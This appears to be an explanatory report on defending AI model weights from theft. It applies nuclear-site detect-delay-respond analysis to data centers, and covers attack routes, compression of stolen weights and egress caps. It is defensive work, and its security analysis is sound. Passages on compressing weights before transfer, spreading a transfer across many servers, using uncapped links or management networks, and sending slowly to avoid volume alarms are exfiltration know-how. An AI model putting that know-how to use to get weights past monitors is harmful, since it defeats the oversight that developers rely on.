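# Detection, delay and response times in the theft of model weights from AI data centers

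## How protection engineers time an attack, and why model weights suit the method

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They hold most of what the developer paid for, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes far less. The thief needs the model's architecture, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights, and computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief is also free of the developer's rules and, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, can strip out the safety training that the developer added before release. No one can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one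 case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Security specialists call this kind of theft exfiltration, which means moving a copy of protected data to a place the defender does not control. Few would promise to keep every attacker out of a data center forever. Engineers who protect buildings stopped making that promise long ago. Instead, they compare how long the attacker still needs after someone has noticed them with how long the defender needs to stop the attack.

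### Detection, delay and response

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) defines a physical protection system as the people, procedures and equipment that protect a site against theft, sabotage and other deliberate attacks. Its three functions are detection, delay and response. Detection starts when a sensor trips and ends only when someone has assessed the alarm and confirmed an attack. Delay comes from fences, walls, locked doors and distance, and engineers measure it as the time an intruder needs to get past them. Response means guards receive the alarm, travel to the intruder and stop the attack.

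The method grew out of worries about nuclear sites. Myre and de Montmollin, in *Physical Protection*, date serious concern about those sites from around 1972. Both worked at Sandia, the American weapons-engineering laboratory in New Mexico, which had spent years protecting nuclear weapons and now turned to the facilities. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, got the analysis down to something an engineer could run on a hand-held programmable calculator. A year later came Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978), written for the Department of Energy, which treats an attack as an ordered list of acts. Each act has two numbers attached: the chance that the defender detects it and the time it takes. One such ordered list is a route. (The 1978 text also names a fourth function, deterrence, and sets it aside, since it depends on how effective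 the attacker believes the system to be.)

Bennett cautioned that the result is only as good as the analyst's choice of routes and the data on them, which is still true. In *The History Of Guns, Gates, And Guards In Nuclear Security*, Sandoval, Williams and Rosano (2020) call the framework as useful now as when Sandia staff built it in the 1970s, though two of the three work at Sandia. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) still describes the protection of its own site under the heading "Detect, Delay, Respond".

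### Eight minutes of barriers, guards five minutes away

Suppose a thief wants an object in a vault. The outer fence has an alarm. Once past the fence, the thief needs 8 minutes to reach the object: 2 to get through a wall, 2 for an inner door and 4 for the vault door. The guards need 5 minutes to reach the vault, including the time someone takes to look at the camera and decide that the alarm is real. For simplicity, the theft counts as complete when the vault opens.

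A thief climbs the fence and sets off the alarm. The guards arrive five minutes later, while the thief still needs three more minutes to cut through the vault door.

If the owner moves the alarm from the fence to the inside of the vault and changes nothing else, the thief still spends 8 minutes getting through the wall and doors, but nobody knows. The alarm sounds only when the vault opens, and the guards arrive 5 minutes late. If the owner then doubles the barrier delay to 16 minutes, the guards are still 5 minutes late. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) makes this point on a training slide: "There is no delay without detection." Thicker steel may deter some thieves and make others work harder, but it gives the guards more time only if the thief reaches it after the alarm sounds.

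Between those two positions lie others:

| Where the alarm goes off | Work the thief has left | When the guards arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the fence | 8 minutes | 3 minutes before the vault opens |
| As the wall gives way | 6 minutes | 1 minute before |
| As the inner door gives way | 4 minutes | 1 minute after |
| As the vault opens | None | 5 minutes after |

Detection is timely if the attacker's remaining work will take longer than the response. Here, detection is timely at the fence and the wall but not from the inner door onwards. The wall is therefore the critical detection point, the last point on the route at which detection is still timely. An alarm beyond it may help the police afterwards but will come too late to save the object.

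Analysts find the critical detection point by counting backwards from the end of the attack. In an example from an Oak Ridge National Laboratory training module, the response time is 100 seconds. The count starts with the 10 seconds the thief needs to get out over the fence, adds 30 seconds for crossing the ground in front of it, and continues inwards until the total exceeds 100. It starts at the exit because a thief who has reached the target still has to leave with it.

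Even a well-placed sensor may miss an attacker, so success is a matter of probability. The probability of interruption is the chance that the response takes effect before the theft is complete. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training course text, equates this with the chance of detecting the attacker at or before the critical detection point. A short formula combines the detection probabilities of the separate sensors. In the vault example, only the sensors at the fence and the wall count, so even a perfect sensor on the inner door would not raise the probability of interruption. The course text also calls for assessing every route and rating the site by the worst one. This is sensible because an attacker who has studied the site can choose the weakest route.

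The guards must also defeat the attackers after interrupting them. Interruption requires arriving in time and in sufficient numbers to make the attackers break off. The course text calls defeating them neutralization and gives it a separate probability.

A response force that is "5 minutes away" may spend little of that time traveling. *Physical Security Modeling* (Osborn, 2020) gives a timeline for an invented nuclear plant. Attackers drive a truck through the sensor fence at second 5 and complete their sabotage at second 285, one second after the guards arrive. Of the 279 seconds between the first detection and the guards' arrival, 120 pass before anyone notifies the response force, and the drive to the attackers takes 10. A few seconds' hesitation over the alarm would let the attackers finish first, and a faster vehicle could save only part of the 10-second drive.

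### Why weights invite this method

Winn Schwartau applied the same comparison to computer security and called it Time Based Security. He considers a system secure if its protection lasts longer than the defender takes to detect an attack and react to it. In his example, he assumes that a shop's plate glass window provides no protection. Detection and reaction together take 121 seconds, so a thief has that long to steal from the shop.

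Most data worth stealing is like the shop. An attacker can take a password or a page of source code almost as soon as they can read it, and no response is quick enough to matter. Model weights take longer to move because they are so large. In 2024, RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. It reasoned that their size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data take advantage of the long transfer time. The transfer is also the attacker's last long task, so it comes after the other chances to detect the attack along the route, and the vault example shows that delay is worth having at that point.

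Weights can also be kept in only a few places. RAND recommends that developers gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. A defender who knows where every copy is can at least try to list the routes to each one and decide where to put alarms.

Both advantages have limits. Thiergart observed in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Each such copy opens routes that an analyst of the main data center may never have timed. The weights' size slows a transfer over a network, but it does much less to slow someone who carries out the storage hardware. An analyst would time that theft much like an ordinary burglary.

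The method is far less suited to algorithmic ideas, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) that some could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. In those cases, the listener would have the idea before anyone could respond.

### RAND's five security levels

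An estimate that a wall takes two minutes to breach assumes an attacker with particular tools and skills, so nuclear analysts first define a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a site must withstand. The nearest equivalent for model weights is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2024 report. RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system can likely thwart, and lists measures that such a system would need at a minimum. The right-hand column shows one measure from each level that relates to detection or delay.

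| Level | Attackers the system can likely thwart | One of the measures RAND adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | A log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Logging of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
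| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts those operations, which is a weaker claim than the table's heading suggests. It also judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. The experts it consulted agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

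An analyst can use this scale to define the attacker, but not to time the attack or the response. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of attacking, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. It then scored each from 1 to 5 for how likely a given class of attacker would be to succeed with it in a single operation. These scores measure feasibility, so a defender can't use them to work out whether an attack takes an hour or a month. RAND asks for rapid incident response from SL2 upwards, but its summary of the measures doesn't specify a response time in minutes. A site could install everything on the SL4 list and still lose the weights because the person with authority to cut the connection couldn't be reached in time.

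The scale's terms have nonetheless come into common use. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American AI companies to be able to deploy SL5 by about 2028. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws its building requirements from the rules that American intelligence agencies apply to rooms for their most sensitive material. Under the standard, how many of those rules a site needs depends on whether its operator is guarding only against the theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also against sabotage. RAND's researchers now call the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a second scale, which covers algorithmic ideas.

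It is harder to establish which security levels developers have reached. RAND designed the levels to fit alongside the safety policies that developers publish voluntarily. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She said that this was her own assessment and that no public statement backed it.

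### Published timings of weight theft

A full path analysis of weight theft would list the routes to the weights and give every task on each route a time and a chance of detection. It would then compare the attacker's remaining time with a measured response time and identify the most vulnerable route. A general web search and a search of research preprints found no such analysis from any developer or institute. Neither search covered the developers' own sites, and a developer might have done the analysis without publishing it. Sandia's 2024 slides recommend keeping the design details of a protection system out of the public domain, and a developer that had timed its own weak points would have good reason to do the same.

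The nearest published work is *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). It proposes a scheme to help move a system from RAND's SL3 to SL4 by lengthening a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. This addresses the attacker's time, but a site that adopted the scheme would still have to measure how long its own staff need to confirm an alarm and stop the transfer.

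## Deciding when a theft is complete and listing the routes to it

In the vault example, the theft counted as complete when the vault door opened. For model weights, the end point needs to be chosen more carefully because it can determine the result of the assessment. Suppose an alarm sounds while an attacker is copying weights out of a data center. The copying will take another 10 hours and the defender needs 24 hours to cut the connection, so the attacker will have the weights 14 hours before the connection is cut. After the copying finishes, the attacker will need another three weeks to get the model running on other machines. An analyst who counts the theft as complete only when the model runs will wrongly report that the defender stops the theft with almost three weeks to spare.

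### Choosing the finish line

An analyst could consider the theft complete when the last byte leaves the site, a usable copy exists outside the site, the attacker can decrypt the copy, or the copy runs.

The last byte's departure is the easiest endpoint to observe, since the byte crosses the defender's own network, and it often comes at about the time the theft is complete. But an attacker who has made a smaller version of the file will finish sooner than the defender expects, and one who has taken an encrypted file without its key still needs the key to complete the theft.

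Counting the theft as complete only when the stolen copy runs is a mistake, as the example shows. The attacker needs time to set up servers, but does so somewhere the defender can't reach.

A theft is best treated as complete when a usable copy exists outside the defender's control. Until then, stopping the attacker still prevents the theft. A copy is "usable" if the attacker can turn it into a working model without anything more from the defender's systems. An encrypted file therefore becomes usable only once the attacker also has the key. Any repair work the attacker must do on a damaged copy counts as happening after the theft.

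Nobody at the site can see the moment a theft is complete, so the analyst has to tie it to a measurable event, such as a certain number of bytes crossing a boundary or a drive passing a gate. When the right point is uncertain, setting it too early is safer than setting it too late.

Nuclear analysts sometimes set the point of completion much earlier. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a chapter from the same 2007 Sandia course that defines the probability of interruption, normally covers the thief's path into the site and out again. It also offers a more conservative goal of interrupting the thief before the target leaves its place. For weights, that would mean stopping the attacker before they start copying. This goal is useful for deciding where to put alarms, but using it to define when a network theft is complete would ignore the transfer, which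 is often the longest task left after an alarm. The earlier point makes more sense when a thief takes a storage drive, because the walk from the rack to the exit lasts only minutes.

### Copying leaves the original in place

Theft of weights over a network leaves the original in place and the model running as before, so the defender can't detect it by checking whether the weights are still there. The defender has to notice the attacker's activity. If nobody does, the developer may learn of the theft only when the model turns up elsewhere.

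A theft of weights can succeed even if the thief is caught. Guards who stop a burglar at the fence get the whole object back, but a defender who cuts off a transfer halfway can't retrieve the half already sent. Even recovering a stolen drive gives little assurance that the weights are contained, since the thief may already have copied it.

A finished theft is therefore permanent, and the defender has to stop every attempt because an attacker who fails can try again. After a theft, the developer can only investigate. A hidden label in the weights, recording when and where a particular copy was in use, might help the developer trace the theft and close the route. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested such a label in a large language model (LLM). They could still read it after further training, but they didn't test it against a thief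 trying to remove it.

### A 2 TB example

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, shows how much data a theft could involve. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the parameters fill 2 terabytes (TB). Developers often store parameters with fewer bits, which reduces precision somewhat but makes the model cheaper to run. The same parameters fill 1 TB at 8 bits each and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

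These sizes are realistic. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a current model whose weights anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or about 1.4 TB. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, has 1 trillion parameters, like the example. Willison's blog post *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists it at 1.03 TB and a later 4-bit version at 594 GB. The 4-bit file is almost a fifth larger than the 500 GB calculated from the parameter count, so an analyst should measure the real files instead of relying on that calculation.

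A site may hold several versions of the same model. The storage system might keep a 2 TB original while the machines that answer users run a 0.5 TB version. An attacker will probably take whichever is easier to get out, so the analyst should note which version each route leads to.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

A thief can compress a model much more than usual because the stolen file can need a lot of repair before it works. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs efficiently.

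To see how much stronger, Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with a close match from a short list of typical patterns, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. They then rebuilt the weights from the patterns and trained the model further to restore its performance.

They tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (7 billion). The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

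| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Original | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The most striking result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but from a 16-bit original it is nearer 14-fold. In the 2 TB example, 16-fold compression leaves 125 GB and 14-fold leaves about 144 GB. Planning for 125 GB is more cautious for a defender.

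The smaller model needed retraining on 1 billion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion in its original training. The same retraining applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than guessing, so the ability must have survived in the compressed file. Retraining takes the thief some money and time, but it happens after the theft is complete, so it gives the defender no extra time to stop the theft.

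How well this would work on a frontier model is much less certain. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per parameter, but it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the experiment doesn't show whether its size or the shorter retraining caused the loss. Even this model is more than a hundred times smaller than the one in the example. MMLU scores may also understate the damage. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of performance on the long programming tasks that help make current models worth stealing.

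The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that attackers could achieve 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss, but the evidence for the upper end is weaker. For Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, Brown and colleagues compared the original weights with the compressed ones and found little difference even at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They didn't run full evaluations of the model at that size, citing limited resources. The small errors in the weights suggest that the compressed model might still work, but they don't establish that it does.

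In the example, 100-fold compression would leave 20 GB. An analyst might test whether that figure changes the conclusion, but should label it as an extrapolation. Compressing the weights to 0.5 TB is standard practice, and 125 GB is a reasonable assumption for a capable attacker.

Compressing the file also takes work inside the data center before the transfer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the defender might detect this computing and that their model of the attack leaves out its cost. An analyst who assumes a 125 GB transfer should therefore add compression to the route as a task, with its own time and chance of detection.

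### When part of a copy is enough

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, and they count an attack as a failure if the defender detects it before the transfer ends. The assumption is plausible, since a model with several layers missing won't work as it stands, but they didn't test how much a thief could repair. That may also depend on the model's design. Kimi K3 divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and uses 16 for each token, so losing a few experts might do less damage than losing a few layers.

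Nuclear analysts deal with partial theft by setting a threshold amount. *Vulnerable Paths and Scenarios* (2007), a set of training slides, uses the theft of a "goal quantity" as one of its examples. An analyst of weight theft can likewise set the number of bytes that would give an attacker a model whose theft the developer could not accept.

The defender should set the threshold for a serious theft in bytes, not as a share of the original file, because an attacker can compress the weights before sending them. If the 2 TB original compresses to 125 GB, the threshold should be 125 GB. A threshold of 10% of the original would be 200 GB, and the attacker would have the whole compressed version before reaching it. The count should include everything that has left over weeks or months and by every route, because an attacker can put the pieces together later.

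In 2023, Shlegeris proposed making old pieces useless by periodically changing the weights in a way that preserves the model's behavior, so that pieces from different periods no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could largely undo the change. They recovered useful weights from one layer with little computation, although recovering a whole model looked much harder. The method may slow a thief down, but on this evidence a defender shouldn't restart the count from zero after each change.

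### Six classes of route

Every route leads from a copy of the weights to the point where the theft is complete, so the analyst first has to find all the copies. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, helps by dividing the computing side of a data center into zones for computing, storage, access from outside, and management. Weights may sit in long-term storage, on a server's local disks or in the memory of the chips running the model. The draft leaves the building and its perimeter to separate work, so the analyst has to add the physical routes.

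The main network carries the site's ordinary traffic. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls theft over this network "in-band". In-band theft needs at least two entries in the list. One covers the gateway that sends answers to users, where Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker hiding pieces of the weights in normal responses. The other covers the data transfer node, a machine for moving large datasets in and out of the site. Transfer times could differ enormously between these two routes.

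The management network lets administrators monitor, restart and update machines remotely. It connects to small controllers that run independently of each server's main operating system, so security software on the server may not detect what they do. A data limit on the main network wouldn't slow a theft by this route, which IAPS calls "out-of-band". The Sandia course teaches analysts to draw a "jump" past a building's intermediate layers when one wall separates an outer area directly from the target room. Analysts may need to draw a similar jump for a management network.

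Physical removal means taking a drive or a whole machine. One modern drive can hold all 2 TB of the example. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026) reports, citing NBC, that thieves had taken more than $100 million of computing and related gear in transit since June. The article doesn't suggest that any of it held model weights, and new equipment on its way to a site normally wouldn't. But these thefts show why the list should include drives that leave the building for repair, disposal or a move to another site.

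People with legitimate access, such as employees, contractors and administrators, can skip some of the tasks that an outsider has to complete. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders if they work inside the data center with some independence. How an insider affects the attacker's times and the chances of detection depends on the insider's permissions.

If the developer rents its computers, the hosting company needs its own entry in the list, because its staff may control the building, the machines and some of the logs that the developer relies on to spot a theft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that a team with executive support at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get at the weights of Anthropic's Claude models on that company's own premises. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out Anthropic's safety commitments.)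 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied the required protections wherever it deployed its models, including in the cloud. Another Anthropic employee said that the policy excluded this threat and doubted that cloud companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year.

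Much of that argument was about whether "insider" in the policy covered a hosting company's staff. A route list can avoid the problem by giving the hosting company its own row. The analyst may still judge an attack through the company unlikely, but reviewers can see that judgment.

The last routes on the list run through other sites that hold copies of the weights. Habryka inferred from the regions where Claude was available that its weights were in many data centers. Guo and Tomlinson note that some developers train a single model across several connected sites, and warn that attackers could target the links between them. Each site has its own guards, networks and staff, so the analyst can't apply the best-protected site's times to the others.

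### Writing each route as a row of tasks

In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, students fill in a table with a detection probability, a delay time and a standard deviation, which shows how much the time might vary, for each task on a route. The table below uses this format for the six classes but omits the standard deviations to save space. All the numbers in it are invented. Each pair of brackets gives the attacker's time, followed by the chance that the defender detects the attack during that task.

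| Route | Tasks, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Main network | Break in (3 days, 10%); reach the weights (5 days, 30%); compress them (12 hours, 20%); send out 125 GB (30 hours, 50%) |
| Management network | Break in (3 days, 10%); reach the controllers (4 days, 15%); reach and compress the weights (2 days, 20%); send out 125 GB (60 hours, 10%) |
| Physical removal | Enter the building (5 minutes, 60%); reach the machine (4 minutes, 50%); remove the drive (3 minutes, 80%); leave (5 minutes, 30%) |
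| Person with legitimate access | Open the weights (10 minutes, 5%); copy them (2 hours, 20%); carry the copy out (10 minutes, 20%) |
| Hosting company | Reach the machine (30 minutes, 5%); copy the weights (6 hours, 10%); carry the copy out (10 minutes, 5%) |
| Another site | Break in (2 days, 5%); reach the weights (2 days, 10%); send out 0.5 TB (40 hours, 10%) |

The analyst should get the times from tests or exercises if possible, and mark any that are guesses. Transfer time is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The detection probabilities must be for confirmed detection.

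Some tasks let the attacker choose which security measure to face. *Vulnerable Paths and Scenarios* recommends assuming that the attacker picks the one least likely to detect them, unless the times needed to defeat the measures differ significantly. For example, an attacker who can read the weights from either of two servers will probably use the less closely watched one. If the attacker has to get past several measures during the same task, such as a file log and a network monitor, the analyst takes the highest of the measures' detection probabilities or combines them by an agreed rule.

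The number of routes grows quickly because a thief can leave by a different way than they entered. In the Sandia course's diagrams, counting each combination of entry and exit squares the number of routes, so a site with 6 ways in has 36 routes. The course recommends merging parts of a route that have the same protection and performance, and keeping a record of the merger, which shortens the list without hiding a weak point.

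Suppose an analyst calculates a probability of interruption of 90% for the main network, 85% for physical removal and 35% for the management network. The site's rating is 35%, the figure for its weakest route, rather than the 70% average. Spending another million dollars on the main network would not change that rating. Snell's *Path ANalysis* describes a Sandia program that applies this rule. The program generates every route through a site, calculates the probability of interruption for each and keeps the lowest.

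### Checking the list against RAND's attack vectors

An incomplete list of routes can make a site look safer than it is, because the missing route may be the weakest. RAND's 38 attack vectors are a useful check on the list. Each vector usually covers only part of a theft, such as obtaining a password, so it corresponds to a way of carrying out a task and seldom to a whole route. The analyst should be able to place each vector in at least one row, or write down why it doesn't belong.

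| RAND's category | Number of vectors | Where to look in the route list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Breaking in over a network |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Breaking in, or posing as someone with legitimate access |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Reaching the weights |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Forgotten copies and alternative ways to log in |
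| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reaching the weights through the AI software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Isolated networks, and leaks of keys or other secrets |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Physical removal, here and at other sites |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | The hosting company, other suppliers and their equipment |
| Human intelligence | 5 | People with legitimate access |

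The row on bypassing security includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", so the analyst should look again for backups, test versions and copies on researchers' own machines. The physical category ranges from misplaced trust in a door lock to a military takeover. A commercial site may reasonably exclude a military takeover, as long as the assessment includes the reason.

Model distillation should be excluded for a different reason: the attacker never obtains a copy of the weights. Instead, the attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train an imitation. The test for when a weight theft is complete therefore doesn't apply, and distillation needs a separate assessment. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original, but the developer may still care a great deal about them.

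RAND doesn't claim its list is exhaustive, and it assumes that capable states have methods security experts don't yet know about. A newly discovered route can lower the site's worst result but can't raise it. So even an assessment that covers all 38 vectors gives the most favorable rating the site's numbers can support.

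## Buying time with limits on outgoing data

Most of the times in a route list depend on the attacker's skill, but the time to send weights out over a network depends mainly on file size and connection speed, and the defender can choose the connection speed. An egress rate limit caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time.

### Size divided by rate

The shortest possible transfer follows from one division:

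Minimum transfer time = file size ÷ permitted rate

File sizes are usually given in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so the analyst first multiplies the size by 8. The 2 TB model in the running example is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), sending it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The table repeats the calculation at three speeds, for the full file and for the 125 GB version a capable attacker might make by compressing the weights.

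| Permitted rate | 2 TB | 125 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 11.6 days |

At 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed for a data center, an attacker finishes copying the compressed file before anyone has looked into the alert. Limiting outgoing data to 1 Mbit/s gives the defender more than a week to stop the transfer.

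A real theft would usually take longer than these minimum times because the attacker shares the connection with ordinary traffic. The minimum is still the figure to plan with, because it holds however skilled the attacker is. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Even an attacker who controls every server behind the cap can't send data faster than it allows, though they can make the file smaller.

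### Working back to the highest safe cap

A defender who knows how quickly the site can react can turn the rule round. The transfer has to last longer than the detection lag (the time from the start of the transfer to the first alarm) plus the response time:

Highest cap = file size ÷ (detection lag + response time)

Suppose the first alarm comes 24 hours after the transfer starts, and staff need another 12 hours to confirm it and cut the connection. The transfer must then take more than 36 hours. For the 125 GB file, that requires a cap below 7.7 Mbit/s, or about 83 GB a day. For the full 2 TB, the cap could be as high as 123 Mbit/s.

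If a defender sets the limit at 123 Mbit/s to protect the 2 TB file, an attacker could still send out the 125 GB file in two and a quarter hours, almost 22 hours before the alarm.

At a cap of 7.7 Mbit/s, the theft and the response finish at the same time, so the defender needs a margin. Halving the cap provides 36 spare hours. If the lag and the response together took 6 hours instead of 36, the cap could rise to 46 Mbit/s with the attacker no better off, leaving room for six times as much legitimate traffic. A developer that finds its cap too tight can therefore spend money on night staff to speed up its response before it considers raising the cap.

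The formula treats the detection lag as fixed, but it depends on how the attacker behaves. Staff will probably notice an attacker who uses the whole permitted rate, because the transfer crowds out normal traffic. At a tenth of that rate, the theft takes ten times as long but may never trigger an alarm for unusual volume. The analyst should repeat the calculation for a slow transfer, using a realistic detection lag for that case. If nobody would ever notice the transfer, no cap satisfies the formula, and the defender needs a different kind of limit.

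### From an upload budget to working controls

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described such a limit in a 2024 blog post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He asked whether a developer could restrict the total data leaving its servers so tightly that an attacker could not send out the weights, even with control of all the servers.

The answer depends on how much text a model produces over its life compared with its size. Greenblatt expected the two to be fairly close for a developer's best model, because if such a model generated vastly more text than it was trained on, the developer would probably have done better to spend more on training. He combined this with Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, and concluded that lifetime output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than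 the weights, and might be similar in size. A limit on outgoing data would work well at the low end of that range but fail at the high end, and he named the ratio as his main uncertainty.

He gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to get past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defense, even without a strong guarantee. He said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. Brown and colleagues later called upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defenses.

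In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun capping outgoing data from the environments that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of a set of more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others followed established practice, but Anthropic singled this one out as experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after breaking into many other systems. It gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't put them into the formula.

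Anthropic also reported that capping its outgoing data improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it first had to find out what was leaving and why. It saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic promised further work on the controls.

The March 2026 draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further by placing the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights. It also calls for hardware that physically limits the data flowing out of each enclave. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connection, so an attacker who gets data past the cap still has to get it out of that network. The draft doesn't yet set a number for the cap, which it lists as an open question.

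OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls that isolate higher-risk research work from the internet, designed so that a single break-in doesn't open a way out. The post doesn't mention a cap on outgoing volume. A site may well need both, because isolation removes only the connections the work can do without, and a cap limits the ones that have to stay open. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface with defenses against exfiltration. It also discusses limiting the rate of access, mainly to prevent distillation and other ways of reconstructing a model from its responses.

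### Caps with and without an alarm

Anthropic caps outgoing data so that staff or software have time to notice unusual traffic and security systems have time to block it. If the theft goes undetected, the cap only slows it.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a higher goal for its hardware cap, which should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". The rule that delay counts only after detection assumes that the thief will eventually get through and still want what is inside. A cap could therefore prevent theft without detection if it made copying the weights take so long that they lost their value first.

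To keep the 125 GB file safe for two years with nobody watching, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 16 kilobits per second, or 171 MB a day. That is almost 500 times lower than the cap that was enough with a 36-hour reaction. For the full 2 TB, the cap would be about 2.7 GB a day.

At roughly six bytes per English word, 171 MB holds about 28 million words. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a popular chatbot. The SL5 draft mainly addresses a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model is more valuable for internal work than for serving customers. According to the draft, the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, the draft calls for other controls.

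Two years is an assumption, and the right period depends on how long the weights stay worth stealing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that a leak lasting months or years may yield a model that no longer has much value. That is plausible if the thief is a commercial rival, who could have a better model by then. It is less convincing if the model could help someone build a weapon, because a newer model doesn't make the old one less capable.

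### Where to enforce the cap and what to count

A software cap on the server that holds the weights fails as soon as the attacker controls that server. Greenblatt proposes putting the limit on the cables that leave the building. Splitters on the fiber would feed several separate monitors, some built from unusual hardware so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all. The monitors could be simple enough to work offline and show their counts on an attached screen. He also wants the cable to be too slow to carry the weights quickly, so that the transfer would still take a long time if every monitor failed.

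Low limits on individual machines can add up to a high limit for the site. *Verifying LLM Inference* describes an attacker who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. If each server may send 1 Mbit/s, together they can send 10 Gbit/s, and the time to send the 2 TB file falls from 185 days to 27 minutes. Similarly, an attacker who has broken into ten data centers with separate caps can send data at the sum of the ten rates.

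The cap also has to cover every link. If a site limits its main connection to 7.7 Mbit/s but leaves a 10 Gbit/s link for backups uncapped, the 125 GB file can be transferred in 100 seconds instead of 36 hours. The management network and the data transfer node each need a limit too, or the analyst must calculate their transfer times at full speed.

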